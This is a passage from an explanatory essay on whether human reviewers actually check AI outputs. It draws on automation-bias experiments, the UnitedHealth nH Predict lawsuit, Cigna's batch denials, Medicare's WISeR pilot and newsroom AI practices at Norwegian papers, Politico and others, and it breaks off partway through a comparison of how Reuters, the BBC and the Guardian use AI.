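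De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish between diagnostic and prognostic tasks, which explains some of these differences. In a diagnostic task, such as identifying a face or finding a fault in an engine, a person could in principle check the answer. In a prognostic task, such as predicting whether someone will repay a loan, nobody can know the answer yet. Most research on automation bias has used diagnostic tasks, and most research on algorithm aversion has used prognostic ones. The distinction fits the puzzle-solvers and the London police, who accepted too much, and the bankers and recruiters in Europe, who rejected too much. It doesn't fit the American résumé experiment, where people followed the AI closely even though hiring is a prediction.

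Independent information seems to matter more. When the Allegheny tool used wrong data about a family's history, the hotline worker had heard the call and could find the right data in the county's records. The European recruiters had nothing to compare the grades with. Explanations of the output don't replace independent information. The recruiters saw how each characteristic had affected each grade, which didn't help them, while the hotline workers saw only a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation might have helped the workers find the fault, but might also have led them not to check the original records.

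Reviewers also need to know how to use the information. The hotline workers had made these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew what a dangerous case looked like without a score. But professional experience isn't always enough. Most of the European recruiters had at least three years of experience, but their work had not taught them to predict how fast a stranger adds numbers.

Reviewers' ability to catch errors may not last. Shaw and Nave cite endoscopy research in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI became worse at diagnosing without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers who joined the hotline after the tool was introduced would catch as many errors. If they don't, the Allegheny result applies only to workers who started before the tool, and reviewers will catch fewer errors as newer workers gradually replace them.

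Feedback could slow this decline. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. Bankers thought it would be especially useful to compare the AI's past recommendations with what borrowers later did. A bank can do this for loans it has made, but the comparison can't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

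An institution controls most of these conditions. It can buy software that shows reviewers either the original file or only a score, and it decides whether they have time to read the file. It can also track outcomes and report them to the reviewers.

### What laboratory tasks can't show

Experimenters know which advice is wrong because they plant the errors, usually far more often than a usable product would make them. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time. A reviewer who meets one error in a hundred cases might check less carefully, because checking so rarely finds anything. But someone who uses the same tool for two years may learn, for example, that it always misjudges self-employed applicants. Seven puzzles or 12 pairs of applicants are too few to reveal either effect.

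The stakes are also different. A European recruiter who followed the AI perfectly would have earned less than a euro more, and a bad choice deprived a stranger of a few euros. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that people may treat a hypothetical call about child abuse quite differently from a real one. The professionals told Gaudeul and colleagues that the set-up was relevant to real life, but they questioned whether income mattered in hiring, thought the interview was far more important than a one-word score suggested, and wanted to see a résumé.

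Field studies avoid these problems but have others. Researchers couldn't ethically show hotline workers false risk scores on purpose, so the Allegheny study depended on an accident, in a county open enough to let researchers examine it. Agencies that hide their faults may also have worse reviewers. The researchers couldn't vary the workers' training, time or access to records, so their explanation of why the workers did well is informed speculation.

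The experiments are least informative about the last of the four links, whether reviewers use the authority they have, because the participants had no manager, no caseload and no job to lose. A recruiter in the European study who thought a grade was discriminatory could reject it with one click, without being asked why.

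## Whether reviewers can act against their employer's interest: health insurance

Unlike the participants in those experiments, reviewers at a health insurer have managers, caseloads and jobs. Their employer also saves money, at least at first, when they wrongly refuse care. American insurers' use of AI in decisions about nursing care is therefore a good test of whether reviewers can protect people at their employer's expense, although lawyers still hold much of the best evidence.

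### How an insurer decides when to stop paying

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. About half of those eligible get their benefits through Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers contract with the government. Suppose a Medicare Advantage member breaks a hip and moves from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for rehabilitation. Her insurer has to pay only while she needs skilled nursing or therapy every day and can't practically get it anywhere else. Her coverage for the stay ends once two therapy sessions a week would be enough, even if she still can't climb stairs.

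UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, uses its subsidiary naviHealth to manage these stays. The company described the process in February 2026 in a court filing, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026):

1. Before admission, a care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, checks whether the stay qualifies.
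2. During the stay, a coordinator sets dates for checking whether the patient still qualifies, and collects records from the facility.
3. The coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician.
4. The medical director reviews the patient's clinical information and decides whether coverage continues.

A patient who loses coverage can appeal to an outside body called a Quality Improvement Organization, and later to a judge.

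During the stay, a program called nH Predict uses the records of similar patients to estimate how long the patient will remain in the facility, how much function she will regain and what help she will need at home. Coordinators use these estimates to prepare for her discharge, for example by ordering safety devices or arranging home care, and to help choose the review dates.

Even this limited use can affect coverage. A coordinator might schedule a review for day 16 if the program predicts 17 days, but wait until day 24 if it predicts 25. A patient who stops qualifying on day 15 would lose coverage about a week earlier with the shorter prediction. The earlier cutoff would be correct under Medicare's rules, but each extra review is another chance to end someone's coverage by mistake.

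### Two accounts of nH Predict

The estate of Gene Lokken and other patients or their families are suing UnitedHealth over the program. The two sides agree on some of what happened to Lokken. He entered hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle, according to his medical records, and was having physical therapy in early July. UnitedHealth then stopped covering his care, and kept refusing to pay despite appeals on his behalf. He has since died.

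They disagree about who or what made such decisions. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians. Citing an investigation by the health news site STAT, they say the company set targets for keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined and fired staff who did not follow the predictions.

For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to each patient, coordinators would have had almost no room for judgement. If it applied to each coordinator's average, a coordinator could have let one patient stay five days longer, but would have had to offset nearly all of those days with shorter stays for other patients. Either way, coordinators would have had a personal reason to follow the program.

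UnitedHealth Group denies these allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September. The company replies more fully in the February filing, where it says that coordinators may approve care but not deny it. It says that only medical directors can end coverage, and that they assess each patient individually against Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict. It also says that naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, and that new medical directors get eight to twelve weeks of training. The company also agreed to produce documents showing that it didn't base medical directors' pay on how many requests they approved or denied.

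But coordinators can affect the number of denials without issuing any themselves. Suppose they review 100 stays and refer 10 to physicians, who end coverage in five. If pressure to match the predictions leads them to refer 30 instead, and the physicians again end coverage in half, there are 15 denials. In practice the physicians would probably end coverage in a smaller share of the extra cases, since more of those patients would clearly qualify. Still, denials would rise unless the physicians continued coverage in every extra case.

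So UnitedHealth's account could be accurate even if nH Predict increased denials. The physicians might read every file without seeing a prediction, while the predictions influenced which files reached them. They would still be a safeguard, because they could stop a wrong denial, but they might never see the case of a patient whose coordinator persuaded the family to accept an early discharge.

### What the court has and hasn't decided

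In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). He allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its coverage documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about members' care.

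This limits what the lawsuit can test. The court won't decide whether any particular patient was medically entitled to more care, and UnitedHealth could win even if its physicians often refused care wrongly, provided that they made the decisions themselves. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance, because they wouldn't have paid as much if they had known that software would replace the promised review. On this theory, human review is part of what members bought, whether or not it would have changed the result.

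The parties then fought over which records UnitedHealth must hand over. The company argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins disagreed in March 2026. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires records on evaluation, pay and discipline for coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. UnitedHealth must also produce documents on:

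- how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions;
- the savings on nursing and rehabilitation care that it expected from buying naviHealth;
- its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the program;
- government investigations into its use of AI for these claims.

Elkins refused the plaintiffs' requests for the program's source code and for the company's general profit figures.

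The records go back to 2017 so that the plaintiffs can compare the company's practices before and after it began using nH Predict in July 2019. Elkins cited a 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is suggestive, but UnitedHealth brought in a new manager and new software at the same time, so it doesn't show which was responsible. It also doesn't show how many of the additional denials were wrong.

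Performance reviews are much better evidence on the alleged 1% target. If managers marked coordinators down for exceeding predicted stays, the reviews should show it. But the public may not see them. *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that the material will not be publicly available.

No court has ruled on whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to decide coverage, and Elkins expressly left that question for later. Nor has the court allowed the plaintiffs to represent other members as a class. In May 2026, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for this and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. Those dates may have moved. At a hearing on 1 September, Elkins let UnitedHealth add a new defence, extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts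 and asked both sides to propose further changes (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). The defence relies on a doctrine that limits lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with a regulator. Georgetown Law's tracker of health lawsuits lists another scheduling order, from 18 September, as the latest major filing.

### Why a 90% reversal rate isn't a 90% error rate

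The plaintiffs also say UnitedHealth knows nH Predict has "a 90% error rate". The figure has spread widely, and Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, was still responding to posts about it in late September. The figure seems to rest on another allegation in the complaint, that more than 90% of denials are reversed on internal appeal or by administrative law judges. The plaintiffs make this allegation "upon information and belief", which means they believe it but don't claim to know it first-hand. UnitedHealth denies the allegation and adds that it appears to concern the whole Medicare Advantage market.

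Even if the reversal rate is right, it covers only the denials that someone appealed. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, of which 200 are wrong, and patients with a strong case are more likely to appeal:

| | Wrong denials | Correct denials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issued | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Appealed | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Reversed | 45 | 0 | 45 |

Appeals succeed 90% of the time (45 out of 50), but only 20% of the denials are wrong. The same appeal results are compatible with any error rate from 4.5%, if all 950 denials that nobody appealed were correct, to 99.5%, if they were all wrong.

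Patients with strong cases may also appeal less often than others, because the sickest and most confused patients need care most and are least able to fight for it. The plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of counting on this, and say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. But that number comes from a study of insurance sold on the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces, not Medicare.

Figures for Medicare Advantage are less extreme. The financial news site 24/7 Wall St. reports that these plans refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, that one in ten refusals was appealed and that four in five appeals succeeded. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake, at least about 8% of the refusals were wrong (80% of 10%). The true share could be far higher, since most refusals were never appealed, or a little lower, since some appeals succeed only after a doctor sends in a missing record.

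A better method is to have independent physicians check a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. The US health department's inspector general did this in a 2022 report on 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers, using denials from one week in June 2019. Of the refusals to approve care in advance, 13% were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. This figure covers many kinds of care and isn't specific to nH Predict, but it shows how different an audit's result can be from a reversal rate.

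None of these figures measures the program's accuracy, because the program predicts the length of a stay, whereas an appeal concerns a decision to stop paying. Comparing predicted stays with actual ones would also mislead if staff followed the predictions. If UnitedHealth stopped paying on the predicted day and the patient went home because she couldn't afford to stay, the prediction would appear correct.

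Like the airline whose passengers seldom pursue their claims, an insurer has little financial reason to prevent wrong refusals if nine in ten patients accept them. UnitedHealth Group mentions in its February filing that the Senate report also discusses a proposed machine-learning tool for flagging likely appeals, which isn't part of the lawsuit. An insurer could use such a tool to find doubtful denials and correct them early, or to be careful only with patients who are likely to appeal.

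### Physician sign-off at Cigna

A physician's signature means little if the physician doesn't read the file. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal documents, that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software identified claims in which the test or treatment didn't match the diagnoses that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed the refusals in batches.

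Cigna replied that the reporting was biased and incomplete. It said the system was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it helped doctors get paid faster for common, relatively inexpensive tests and treatments. It added that nobody went without care as a result, because the review took place after treatment.

This reply answers part of the criticism. A patient who gets an unexpected bill for a blood test is much better off than one who has to leave a nursing facility, and if a claim has the wrong code, there may be little for a doctor to judge. But the review was still a token one. If the claims needed no medical judgement, the doctor's signature added nothing, and if some did, 1.2 seconds wasn't enough time to exercise it. Outsiders rarely get to see review times like these.

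### Medicare's pilot

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, long avoided requiring approval before treatment. In January 2026 it began testing such a requirement in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), covers 13 services that the Trump administration considers prone to fraud or misuse, including steroid injections for back pain. A private vendor in each state uses AI to help screen approval requests.

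According to Terzo (2026), in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*, vendors in the pilot earn up to 20% of what Medicare saves by not paying for care. When the agency that runs Medicare announced the pilot, it said that licensed clinicians, not machines, would make the final decision to refuse a request. A human therefore makes every refusal, but that person works for a company that profits from refusals. If a clinician refuses a $2,000 procedure and the patient never has it, the vendor could earn up to $400, but it earns nothing if the clinician approves the procedure.

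A Medicare Advantage insurer keeps more of what it saves than a WISeR vendor does, so it has a stronger incentive to refuse any one request. But its members can move to another insurer if it refuses too often, whereas patients in the pilot can't change vendors unless they travel to another state for treatment. A vendor therefore has less reason to worry about its reputation with patients, though it still has to satisfy the government.

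Early figures on the pilot came out only after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. Terzo reports that two vendors refused 5,944 requests in three months and left one unanswered for 83 days. Refusals are common enough to affect thousands of people, but we can't calculate the refusal rate without the total number of requests, and we can't tell from one long wait how long patients typically wait.

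Patients can also be harmed when the vendor approves their treatment. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection every quarter. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval and had to come back about a month later. He got the injection, but the two trips took ten hours of driving. This harm would not appear in a count of refusals, and a clinician who reviewed only refusals would not see it.

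### The insurers' case

Insurers have good reasons to review care, and some of them benefit patients. UnitedHealth Group points out that Congress designed Medicare Advantage partly so that private plans would control costs. It quotes Medicare's description of such review as a way to "reduce inappropriate utilization, and promote cost-efficient care". Money spent on unnecessary days in a nursing facility isn't available for other patients, and most people would rather recover at home if they safely can. A prediction may make that possible by helping a coordinator arrange home care in time.

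Insurers' reviewers are under pressure, but the people who recommend care, including treating doctors, can also have financial interests. A nursing facility that charges by the day earns more when a patient stays longer, and a clinic that gives injections earns more when it gives more of them. A reviewer with no reason to control spending might approve everything.

UnitedHealth's division of authority also favours patients, at least on paper, because it makes coverage harder to end than to approve. One coordinator can approve a stay, but ending coverage requires a referral and a physician.

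These arguments strongly support having someone review care, but they give less support to paying the reviewer's employer for each refusal. A wrong refusal saves as much money as a correct one unless somebody challenges it. An insurer that wanted to prevent only unnecessary care would need to find out how many days of necessary care it had refused, including for patients who never complained.

### Does a physician's signature change the incentive?

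Under the EU's Article 22, a meaningful human decision takes a case outside the rules on automated decisions. American rules on health coverage more often require a human decision. Medicare's February 2024 guidance allows Medicare Advantage insurers to use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care, but they can't end coverage because of the prediction alone and must look at the patient's own condition. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, lets only a physician or another qualified health professional refuse care as medically unnecessary. It also bars insurers from basing such decisions solely on data about groups of patients. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) set out the existing federal and state protections in May 2026, when Congress was considering AI legislation.

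A rule that required only a physician's signature would have changed little at UnitedHealth, which says a physician already makes every denial, or at Cigna, where a physician signed every denial. The American rules also require the decision to reflect the individual patient. Whether this requirement changes an insurer's incentive depends on how much of the physician's time it takes to meet.

Suppose a physician's time costs $180 an hour. A 20-minute review then costs $60, and a 1.2-second review costs 6 cents. The savings from refusing care might look like this:

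| | Saved by refusing | Saving after a 1.2-second review | Saving after a 20-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test | $80 | $79.94 | $20 |
| Five days in a nursing facility | $2,000 | $1,999.94 | $1,940 |

These prices are made up, but they show where a serious review requirement would affect the insurer's decision. Refusing blood tests would save little, if anything, especially since the physician would approve some of them after reading the files, so the insurer might pay for them all. For the nursing stay, even a careful review costs very little compared with the savings, so the insurer still gains from sending as many doubtful cases as possible to its physicians.

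Patients who need expensive care therefore depend on the willingness of the insurer's physicians to say no to the insurer. Many physicians may well be willing, because they have professional duties and a licence that the insurer doesn't control, and UnitedHealth says it doesn't pay them for each denial. But they usually decide without meeting the patient, using records collected by coordinators, who also choose which cases to refer. A law about who may refuse care doesn't stop an insurer from judging the coordinators by how closely their patients' lengths of stay match a prediction.

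## Whether editors protect journalism's public role when AI is used

Newspaper readers often can't tell when an editor has failed them, whereas a patient knows when her insurer stops paying for her nursing care. Readers may notice that a politician was misquoted, but they won't notice that no reporter attended a council meeting. They rely on editors to judge what matters as well as what is true, and those editors usually work for companies that earn money from readers' attention. This conflict is much older than AI-written text, so this section starts with how editors handled earlier software that counts readers.

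### What audience figures did to newsrooms

American journalists long tried to keep the business side of their newspapers away from the news. The publisher Joseph Pulitzer wrote in 1904 that editors and reporters belonged to a profession, whereas the man in the "counting-room" was in business. At the Chicago Tribune, journalists and business staff used separate lifts. Print journalists also paid little attention to their readers, and dismissed most readers' letters as "insane".

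Software now shows editors in real time how many people are reading each story. On most American news sites, more page views can bring in more advertising money (Stanford News, 2018). In *Making Peace with Metrics*, Christin and Petre (2020) studied how journalists reacted to these numbers, using 177 interviews and long periods of observation in New York and Paris, mostly between 2011 and 2015.

The effect of traffic data depended heavily on the employer. *The Traffic Factories* (Petre, 2015) compared two organisations that bought the same software from Chartbeat. Gawker Media, a network of blogs, showed its most-read stories on a live screen, publicly ranked its writers by traffic and paid bonuses based on visitor numbers. One Gawker editor had "traffic-whoring days", when a writer could post whatever would raise the Chartbeat figures, such as "dancing cat videos". At the New York Times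 the figures were far less prominent, and editors who used them did so mostly to confirm decisions they had already made.

This fits the view that an institution's aims matter more than its tools. But Gawker and the Times differed in many other ways, and interviews can't establish how much the published stories changed. Petre calls for systematic studies of the content to answer that question.

Journalists' own accounts may not reliably show how much pressure to attract traffic affects their work. Gawker's writers generally didn't feel that the traffic system limited their editorial freedom. At one New York website, editors based important decisions on clicks, while staff writers were fairly unconcerned about them. At a Paris website, the editors were torn and the writers fixated on the numbers. A writer may feel free because the editor has already considered clicks when assigning stories.

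Professional norms did lead to some resistance. Many reporters first saw audience figures as a threat to good journalism, but over the following decade most came to accept them, partly by deciding which numbers were respectable. Many thought, for example, that the time readers spent on a page was a better sign of quality than clicks, which favoured celebrity slide shows. Others argued that popular posts paid for serious ones. Christin and Petre found that this acceptance could break down when managers tied the figures too openly to revenue. Morale fell, staff resisted, and in extreme cases the organisation collapsed. Journalists seem to have been better at resisting blunt demands for clicks than the influence of numbers they respected.

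Editors can fail part of the public without noticing, and audience data can reveal whom they are failing if someone looks for this. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, based on 2026 interviews with 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics, quotes the consultant David Caswell on his time at the BBC during Britain's EU referendum. He says the newsroom missed the anger in half the country because everyone in it lived in or near London. Martin Schori, formerly of the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, describes figures showing that women read little of its politics coverage. He took this as a sign that the paper covered politics in a way that didn't appeal to them.

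### Accurate stories, chosen for clicks

In August 2013, the top story on CNN's website was the singer Miley Cyrus's performance at an awards show. The satirical newspaper The Onion published a spoof article under the name of CNN's digital editor, admitting that the story was there to raise traffic and advertising revenue. According to Petre, the real editor later confirmed that it had drawn more traffic than any other story on the site that day. That doesn't prove why CNN put it at the top, but it illustrates the difficulty of relying on editors to protect journalism's public role. Cyrus really had performed, so an editor checking the story for accuracy could have approved every word.

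Reviewing AI-written text for errors has the same limitation. An AI system might offer an editor three accurate headlines, and she might pick the one most likely to attract clicks. She has read the output, understood it and exercised her authority, yet she may have chosen that headline because of her employer's business model.

AI could still help newspapers cover unpopular subjects by making the stories cheaper. Take a newspaper that earns €10 in advertising for every 1,000 views. A crime story gets 10,000 views and a report on the hospital board gets 2,000. If a reporter writes them, each costs €60. If AI drafts them from recordings and an editor checks them carefully, each costs €15. (All of these numbers are invented.)

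| | Advertising revenue | Profit if a reporter writes it | Profit if AI drafts it and an editor checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime story | €100 | €40 | €85 |
| Hospital board report | €20 | −€40 | €5 |

With AI, the hospital report stops losing money, and some editors hope for something similar. In the Columbia Journalism Review's set of interviews *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), Eileen O'Reilly, who oversees standards and AI at the news site Axios, says that too few reporters cover city councils and school boards. She hopes AI can summarise transcripts of their meetings so that reporters can follow up on anything important.

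But suppose the newspaper's editor has time to check only 12 drafts a day, and 12 crime stories are already waiting. Replacing one of them with the hospital report would cost the paper €80. The editor's time now limits coverage, and a publisher that cares only about revenue will want her to spend it on crime. Whether AI broadens the news therefore depends partly on how many editors the publisher employs and which stories it asks them to put first.

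### A cheap check in Norway

Norwegian newspapers provide the most favourable evidence on how much work a proper check takes. VG, the country's largest newspaper, publishes roughly 200 articles a day and uses an AI model to propose headlines, search keywords and similar details. Trattner (2026) reports in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* that a second model checks the suggestions before any journalist sees them. In October it rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the remaining suggestions, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

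The second model saves people from reading the many suggestions it rejects. But it may reject good suggestions and let bad ones through, so its rejection rate isn't an error rate.

At the regional daily Bergens Tidende, reporters publish 15 to 20 of their own stories a day. The paper doesn't currently allow AI to write them, but AI does write a short version of each finished story. The reporter who wrote the original checks it, and then an editor does. The paper's development editor estimates the times as follows:

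| Task | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Reporter writes the short version by hand | 3–5 minutes |
| Reporter checks the AI's short version | A few seconds to 2 minutes |
| Editor checks it too | 1–2 minutes |

If the editor would have looked at a version written without AI anyway, AI saves the reporter one to five minutes a story, or between 15 and 100 minutes a day across the newsroom.

Trattner says the check is fast because the reporter who does it already knows what happened and doesn't have to work out what a correct summary would look like. Similarly, child welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County who had heard a call themselves could tell that a risk score was wrong. Office workers are often in a worse position. Trattner cites a survey in which American employees spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece of AI work that looked finished but wasn't.

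The development editor guesses that about one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or it leaves out what the reporter considers the most important point. An outsider could catch the clumsy grammar, but noticing the omission takes someone who knows the story and has thought about why it matters. Invented facts are "almost never" a problem, he says, and as far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake in a short version.

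These numbers are estimates, and a newspaper can only count mistakes that somebody noticed. Trattner also discloses that Bergens Tidende and Schibsted Media, which owns both it and VG, help fund his research centre. Summarising a story that a reporter has just finished is much easier than most tasks. An AI specialist at Schibsted told him that invented facts are "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content generally. The good results owe a lot to the newspaper's decision, before any review began, to use AI for a small task and have the person best able to check the work do so.

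After Fjell-Ljom, a local paper in Røros, Norway, tested AI on hundreds of stories, Vold (2026) concluded in *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* that a good model isn't enough and that the newsroom must control the workflow. Not all newsrooms have that control. *KI-mentorene har rundet 60 redaksjoner* (Silvola, 2026) describes two mentors who have advised some 60 newsrooms and often find that their job is to slow things down. One of them says he has seen serious lapses and fears that a single bad AI mistake could make a local paper lose trust that took years to earn.

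### Errors that got past editors

A reporter at the Wisconsin State Journal quoted a business owner in a story about a local development. AI had invented the owner, the business and the quotation. The newspaper fired the reporter, according to an editor at another Wisconsin newsroom who spoke to CJR.

This reporter may not have been in a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for something she barely controlled, because she could have phoned the business. But an editor would normally have read the story too, and could have looked the business up. The newspaper blamed the reporter when it dismissed her, but we can't tell from the dismissal how many other stories she and her editor had to finish that day, which would help explain why neither of them checked.

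Newsroom rules often hold individual journalists responsible for what they publish. Bloomberg's head of editorial standards told the Columbia Journalism Review that Bloomberg publishes nothing without human oversight and holds every journalist responsible for every word. This gives journalists a strong reason to be careful, but it gives their managers less reason to worry about how much writing they ask for.

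The New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as saying something he had never said. The words came from an AI-generated summary of his views, and *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) lists the case among similar incidents. An editor can't tell from a finished story whether a quotation came from a recording or a chatbot. To find out, she would have to ask the reporter for the recording, and few editors can do that for every quotation.

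It is even harder for an editor to know what she is reviewing when the writer is an outside contributor rather than a staff reporter. The Australian news site Crikey took down a series of articles because their writer had used ChatGPT while editing them, against its strict AI policy. The Mississippi Free Press ran an AI-written column by a fake author and became suspicious only when the invoice arrived in a different name. In Norway, the regional newspaper Adresseavisen faced questions after several of its contributors' pieces showed strong signs of AI use. Its editor-in-chief blamed the paper's unclear rules and said that it would now tell contributors to write opinion pieces themselves (Greger (2026), in *Nye funn*).

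A rule that people must review AI output only works if they know which text it applies to. The reviewers in earlier examples, such as recruiters and insurance doctors, knew that a machine had produced the recommendation. But an editor may take AI text for a colleague's work and check it for the mistakes that colleagues usually make.

Knowing that AI is in use isn't always enough to catch its errors, however. The Daily Beast, an American political tabloid, openly experimented with AI-written summaries of about 150 words. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that an error got through despite the tabloid's safeguards. The task resembles the one at Bergens Tidende, so keeping the task small doesn't guarantee that someone will catch every mistake.

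These incidents are useful mainly for showing where review breaks down. In most of them, the editor had no sign that there was anything unusual to check. They don't show how often editors fail, because Tobitt's list in Press Gazette collects mistakes and leaves out the thousands of AI-assisted articles that caused no trouble. Journalists also invented quotations and sources long before chatbots existed.

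### Products "outside the newsroom"

At Politico, an American political news company, management launched AI products that no editor reviewed. The journalists' union had negotiated a contract in 2024 that required 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduced AI tools that would significantly affect their jobs. The contract also required any AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

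Politico published AI-generated live summaries near the top of its homepage during the Democratic convention in August 2024 and again during the vice-presidential debate. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), a union statement, says an arbitrator found that the summaries contained factual errors, that nobody edited them, and that Politico didn't correct them. One used "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars. According to the union's account in Talking Biz News, the company quietly removed the mistakes without following its usual corrections procedure.

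The second product, Report-Builder, generated 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers, with headlines and citations to articles by named journalists. These reports also contained "glaring errors" and received no editorial review.

Politico's management argued that normal editorial standards didn't apply. Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, reports testimony by Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief. Asked whether he would publish some of the error-filled reports as articles, he said no, because the information "does not reflect reality". But he argued that Report-Builder sat "outside the newsroom", since product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff didn't review its output. MediaPost's *AI Fail* quotes him saying he wouldn't publish a report as an article "because it's not an article".

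This argument is circular if the question is whether editors should have reviewed the reports. It has some merit, because search results aren't articles either and nobody expects an editor to read them first. But a subscriber who sees Politico's name on a report and its journalists' work in the citations has good reason to think the newsroom stands behind it.

In November 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract with both products. He wrote that AI was "the clear winner" if the goal was speed and accuracy and accountability could be sacrificed for it. But if accuracy and accountability were the baseline, he wrote, AI as Politico had used it couldn't yet match people. In 2026 the company agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to bring back the live summaries, according to NewsGuild's *VICTORY*.

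Most of the detail about the ruling comes from the side that won, but *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) reproduces in full a statement from Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief. They said that they respected the decision, that "we must adapt quickly" and that Politico didn't plan to be left behind. The head of Politico's owner, the German publisher Axel Springer, had already called on staff to use AI in "all areas of work".

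The case is weak evidence about whether editors catch AI's errors, because they had no chance to. It is much better evidence that an employer can avoid its own reviewers by deciding that a product isn't journalism. A contract that the journalists could enforce stopped Politico. The union at the New York Times has asked for similar protection, including a rule requiring human oversight of any use of AI. A union negotiator told CJR that management struck out or changed most of the union's proposals, including that one, though it said it cared about the same issues.

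### Too much to check

Even a newsroom that sends everything to an editor may give her more than she can read. In the Reuters Institute's interviews, almost every newsroom still treated human oversight as the main safeguard for AI-generated content, but several people said it was straining their staff. Annika Ruoranen, who used to lead responsible AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, called the middle managers there "super packed". They were already handling the daily news and the quality of stories when she had to ask them to take on AI governance.

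At the Indian news site Scroll, editors examined AI-assisted text far more closely than they would a colleague's. Sannuta Raghu, its head of AI, said this was causing fatigue. Scroll responded by limiting how much AI-assisted output it expects staff to review.

Unlike a rule that merely requires review, a cap like this protects the time an editor has for each item. An editor who has two hours for AI-assisted drafts and needs six minutes for each can check 20 properly. With 60 drafts, she would have only two minutes for each. But the cap works only if the publisher holds back the other 40 or hires someone to read them. If it publishes them unread, or moves them to a product team as Politico did, the cap will leave the editor less tired without making readers any safer.

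Publishers have a reason to resist such limits. The Reuters Institute cites a study of 448 newsrooms by the consultancy FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, in which time saved was the most common measure of AI's success, at 42%. Careful checking counts against AI on that measure, because the time an editor spends finding a false quotation reduces the time saved.

Time saved can be a reasonable measure, since a reporter who spends less time on summaries has more for interviews. But a newsroom would have to find out how its staff used that time to know whether the public benefits.

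Most newsrooms' written policies don't settle these questions. Tomás Dodds and two colleagues studied 37 newsroom AI guidelines from 17 countries. Dodds says in the Reuters Institute's *AI newsroom guidelines look very similar, says a researcher who studied them* that the documents closely resembled one another and stressed human oversight. Editors-in-chief or parent companies had written many of them without consulting journalists. Rules written without their input may well require more checking than the news desk has time for.

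### Does funding predict how newsrooms use AI?

If commercial pressure is the problem, newsrooms with different sources of money should use AI differently. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026), in *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way*, compared three and found that each uses AI in line with its funding, editorial values and business priorities. The funding descriptions in this table are general background:

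| | Main source of money | Main use of AI | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Sells news to financial firms and other media | Speeding up financial reporting | Journalists verify all AI-generated content before publication |
| BBC | Licence fee paid by British households | Summaries, editing and translation | Mandatory, with clear labels |
| The Guardian | Readers' contributions, subscriptions and advertising, under a trust's ownership | Support tasks such as transcription and document analysis | AI stays in a supporting role |

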